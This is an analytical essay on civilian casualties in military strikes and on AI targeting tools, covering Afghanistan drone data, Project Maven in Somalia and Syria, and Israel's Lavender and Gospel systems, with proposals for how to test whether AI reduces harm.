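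Civilians also die in attacks that hit the right target. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for JCOA, a Joint Staff division that studies lessons from operations, distinguishes misidentification from collateral damage. Troops misidentify civilians when they mistake them for enemies, and they cause collateral damage when an attack on real enemies also hits civilians nearby. Better target recognition mainly reduces harm from misidentification. In Afghanistan, misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties, although the United States had put more effort into reducing collateral damage.

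### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Using classified records from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011, Lewis found that a drone attack was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as an attack by a crewed aircraft. Drones ought to be better than jets at sparing civilians, because their crews can watch a target for hours at no risk to themselves.

According to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), the Guardian reported that drones had "caused 10 times more civilian casualties" than crewed fighters. That describes total casualties, but Lewis had compared rates. In a clarification quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, he explained that drones and crewed aircraft made very different numbers of attacks, so drones' higher rate did not mean that they had harmed more people. When an attack did harm civilians,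 the average number of casualties was about the same for both.

In a hypothetical campaign, crewed aircraft make 1,000 attacks, of which 1% harm civilians, and drones make 50, of which 10% harm civilians. Crewed aircraft therefore make ten harmful attacks and drones make five. Each drone attack is ten times as likely to harm civilians, but drones account for only a third of the harmful attacks.

Lewis reconstructed the drone strikes that had harmed civilians and found several common causes. Operators and image analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters and in delaying a strike when they could. The work was spread across so many places that someone often had information that would have stopped the attack but did not share it, as at Uruzgan. Crews also knew too little about what was happening around the target.

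One cause of civilian harm was the use of small weapons, which crews chose to limit the damage. These did not always kill the target the first time, so crews fired again, sometimes after other people had come to help the wounded.

The study behind the comparison and its data are classified, so outsiders can read only an executive summary. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, complained about this but saw good reason to believe the result, since the Pentagon had little incentive to exaggerate the harm it caused. That makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but outsiders still can't check the method.

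The public summary also does not show whether drones and jets had similar tasks. Suppose any aircraft harms civilians in 2% of attacks in open country and 12% of attacks in villages. If drones make nine-tenths of their attacks in villages and jets only one-tenth, drones will harm civilians in 11% of attacks and jets in 3%, even though neither is more careful. A difference in tasks could therefore explain part of the tenfold gap Lewis found, but it could explain the whole gap only if some tasks were at least ten times as dangerous to civilians as others.

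Classifying attacks by the aircraft that fired also hides how much crewed aircraft depend on drones. At Uruzgan, a drone crew described the convoy and two helicopters destroyed it, so the attack would count as one by crewed aircraft. Geographical Imaginations makes this point about air power in general. Lewis did not expect the same ratio in other places or years, but he expected the causes to persist unless somebody dealt with them.

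His result is strong evidence that a drone's camera and precise weapons are not enough to protect civilians. It doesn't show that drones are bound to do worse, because better training and communication could remove some of the causes he found. Reported civilian deaths per CIA drone strike in Pakistan fell from more than three under President George W. Bush to fewer than one under President Barack Obama, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures reproduced by Geographical Imaginations.

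### How harm fell in Afghanistan after 2009

In 2007, the commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan ordered his troops to reduce civilian casualties. According to Lewis, that order and those that followed in 2008 had little effect. A new commander issued another in 2009. Its text was similar to the earlier ones, but he and his subordinates insisted that troops follow it, and casualties began to fall. A revised order in 2010 worked better because it drew on an analysis of past incidents.

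JCOA describes other changes in the same years, including better training before deployment, practice in waiting before firing, a staff cell that tracked civilian casualties, and equipment such as warning lasers. It also recommends long-range optics, which can show whether a man is holding a rifle or a farm tool, and surveillance that lets troops learn an area's normal routine. It found no sign that the greater care had made missions less effective or led to more deaths among friendly troops.

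Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much the orders, the training or the sensors each contributed. The failed orders of 2007 and 2008 suggest that a written order achieves little if it ignores the causes of casualties and commanders don't enforce it. Better sensors may well have helped once troops had reason to use them patiently.

Lewis's account warrants caution because reliable casualty figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, which makes earlier levels hard to know, and because he was judging reforms that he and his colleagues had helped design. But his account does not depend entirely on totals. He also found that the average number of casualties per harmful airstrike had fallen, which a drop in the number of airstrikes would not by itself explain.

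### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven, which later gave the Maven Smart System its name, began by training software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept published an investigation of the software's early use. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that in December 2017 the software reached Somalia, where the United States was fighting al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group. He takes the date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

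Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the full article, gives the counts. The deaths-per-strike row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

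Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (153 × 25/64). The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

The rise in the rate may be partly due to chance. It went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had not changed, a difference this large would turn up roughly one time in four. A single strike can also change the death count substantially. One like the 2021 attack in Kabul, which killed ten people, would have raised the earlier total of 25 by 40%.

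*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article in The Intercept, does not claim that AI caused the rise. The headline is accurate, but many readers will infer that claim from it. According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi names other causes and writes that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish.

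### What else changed in Somalia

The most important rival explanation is a change in the rules for strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that commanders had previously needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. After the designation, they needed only reasonable certainty that a person belonged to an armed group, and could accept civilian deaths within the limits of the law of war. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

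Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told Amnesty that the new rules went further still. He said a man could become a target because of his age, sex, location and closeness to known members of al-Shabaab. US Africa Command said this did not accurately describe its standards. Bolduc told The Intercept that the command was making strikes it would not have made before.

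The timing supports this explanation. Amnesty dates the steep rise in strikes to April 2017, when Maven was not yet in Somalia. Of the 14 civilians killed in the five attacks Amnesty investigated, ten died between 16 October and 6 December 2017, before the software arrived or at about the same time. Airwars's "before" period therefore combines more than a year of strict rules with about nine months of loose ones. A fairer analysis would compare three periods: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with it.

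Even that might not fully separate the two causes, because the new rules could have made the software more dangerous. Under the old rules, spotting a man beside a suspect's car only started an inquiry. If Bolduc is right, the same sighting could later be most of the evidence needed to kill him. A camera can supply that sighting, so software that finds more men and more cars would produce more targets. This is a guess about how the rules and the software could interact, as no public record shows what Maven contributed to any particular strike in Somalia.

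Recognising objects would also not prevent the kind of mistakes Amnesty describes. On 12 November 2017, a US strike killed three farmers who had been irrigating their land late at night, as people in the area often do. A perfect detector would have correctly identified three men beside a road, but the people who ordered the strike also needed to know why the men were there.

Bot Mutiny relays a claim from Manson's book that Maven's first models recognised objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of video from there.

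### How the counting changed

In 2019 Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had estimated that US attacks since 2007 had killed 10 to 58 civilians. After a nine-month review that added many Somali news and social media sources, Airwars (2020) put the likely figure at 71 to 139. The review covered the years before and after Maven, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase. But if more Somalis were posting photographs and names online by 2019 than in 2016, researchers would have found a larger share of the later deaths.

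The number of strikes is uncertain too. *Back Again* (2023), a legal study that used Airwars data, counted 329 likely US airstrikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. Other forces may have carried out some of the remaining 84. A writer on Hiiraan Online warned that Airwars's broad criteria help expose secret US strikes but can mislead people who ignore the caveats.

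Strikes missing from the record could also distort the share found to harm civilians. A strike that kills a family attracts attention even if the military doesn't announce it, but an unannounced strike on an empty hut in the bush may go unrecorded. If the military became less willing to announce strikes, the recorded share that harmed civilians would rise even if its aim stayed the same.

The official count is no better for this purpose. On 1 April 2018, a strike near El Buur killed a woman and a child. The command first reported five dead "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted the two deaths a year later. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon inquiry found that those involved had followed standard procedures. If that is right, the procedures allowed the deaths, and a count of broken rules would not include them.

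A later tally, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, puts likely civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, of which US forces have confirmed five. The gap may widen because the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025 and has acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*.

The Somali figures do not support the claim that AI made strikes safer, and they fall well short of showing that it made them more dangerous. Deaths fairly clearly rose, but looser rules and more frequent strikes would probably have caused much of the increase without any software.

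### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role is easier to trace in one attack in Syria. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the American cameras were pointed at the compound. Shabibi, again relying on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

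Shabibi identifies the vehicle as one in which two friends were driving a farm worker called Barakat home from an olive press. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true and he was in that vehicle, the software made the outcome worse by detecting the vehicle correctly. Without the alert, the Americans might not have noticed the men at all. Somebody then had to judge who was inside, because Maven's detection could not show that.

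This case shows that a more sensitive detector can bring more innocent people under suspicion. If watchers notice 20 vehicles on their own and software finds another 20, they have twice as many drivers to judge, perhaps in the same few minutes. The case doesn't show that commanders should do without such software, because the same alert could have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters to the compound.

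### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of two systems in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel, has caused the fiercest argument about AI and targeting. Kahn and colleagues describe them as decision-support systems that search large databases of suspected fighters and make recommendations about targets. Broadly, Lavender deals with people, and Gospel with buildings and other structures.

The best-known account of Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said the army used the system knowing that about one mark in ten was wrong, and that it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill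 one junior fighter.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They make this useful correction in a footnote and treat the wider controversy as outside the paper's scope, so it does not settle the matter. Both accounts could also be true, since commanders can set a low standard and officers can still check too quickly whether a target meets it.

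The threshold for targeting someone can matter as much as the software. The table uses a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 3,000 of them fighters, and a program that gives everyone a score. The commander decides how high a score must be before a person becomes a target.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 1,500 (50%) | 2,700 (90%) |
| Civilians marked | 97 (0.1%) | 1,940 (2%) |
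| Share of marked people who are civilians | 6% | 42% |

Both columns use the same software. By lowering the threshold, the commander finds 1,200 more fighters and marks 1,843 more civilians. An error rate for such a system therefore means little without the threshold and the definition of a fighter. If the program's makers count a policeman or a former member as a fighter, they will record fewer errors even though the program marks the same people.

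A second threshold sets how many bystanders an attack may kill, and it can matter even more. If an army kills 1,000 targets, a tenth of them civilians marked by mistake, and nobody else dies, it kills 100 civilians. If all 1,000 are fighters but each attack also kills an average of three bystanders, it kills 3,000 civilians, and better identification of targets would not prevent those deaths.

In an essay on the 2014 war in Gaza, which Geographical Imaginations quotes, Ann Rogers argued that drones contribute to civilian deaths because of their strengths. They can watch for a long time and find more possible targets, and their accuracy and low risk make commanders more willing to use them. Geographical Imaginations objected that she had accepted Israel's description of its targeting as discriminating. If that description was wrong, the main problem was Israel's standards for attacking rather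 than the drones.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Israel has confirmed in a statement that Lavender exists and that analysts use it. The review times, the error rate and the thresholds come from anonymous testimony, which the military partly disputes. Gaza's total death toll can't settle the question either, because the health ministry does not count fighters and civilians separately and no public record shows which strikes began with a recommendation from either system.

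### The case that AI reduces harm, and how to test it

The argument that AI should reduce civilian harm is a serious one, and some of its best support comes from Lewis's work on what goes wrong without AI. He found that people often attacked civilians because they didn't have information that would have stopped them, though somebody else did. A shared system could show the commander the analyst's report of a child, or check every target against the no-strike list, which nobody managed to check at Kunduz. Since misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, even a modest improvement in recognising civilians could save many lives.

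Software also saves armed forces time that they could spend on checking, and the Afghan reforms suggest that doing so would not weaken their operations. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. The software may be capable of protecting civilians but, as Shabibi points out, there is no evidence that it did so in Somalia.

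The missing evidence is mostly a matter of record-keeping. To test the claim, independent researchers would need a record of every strike and every proposed strike, including:

- what the software recommended, with its score and the threshold in force
- what other evidence people had, how long they took to review it, and who approved the attack
- the type of target, and whether the force had planned the attack in advance or found the target during the mission
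- the rules that applied that day and the number of civilian deaths the commander expected
- what people on the ground found afterwards, by the same method throughout

Rejected proposals matter because a good system's main benefit may be the attacks it prevents. Lewis wanted analysts to count the targets that forces had not attacked, and to separate those they lacked the intelligence to attack from those they spared because of restrictions such as concern for civilians.

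Researchers would also need strikes made without the software for comparison. The largest recent campaign offers too few, since Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes on Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). An armed force could instead introduce a new tool in some units a few months before others, choosing the first units at random and keeping the rules the same for all units.

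The test would need about 1,100 strikes with the software and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a fall from 4% to 2% in the share of strikes that harm civilians. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 of each. The Somali comparison had 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other.
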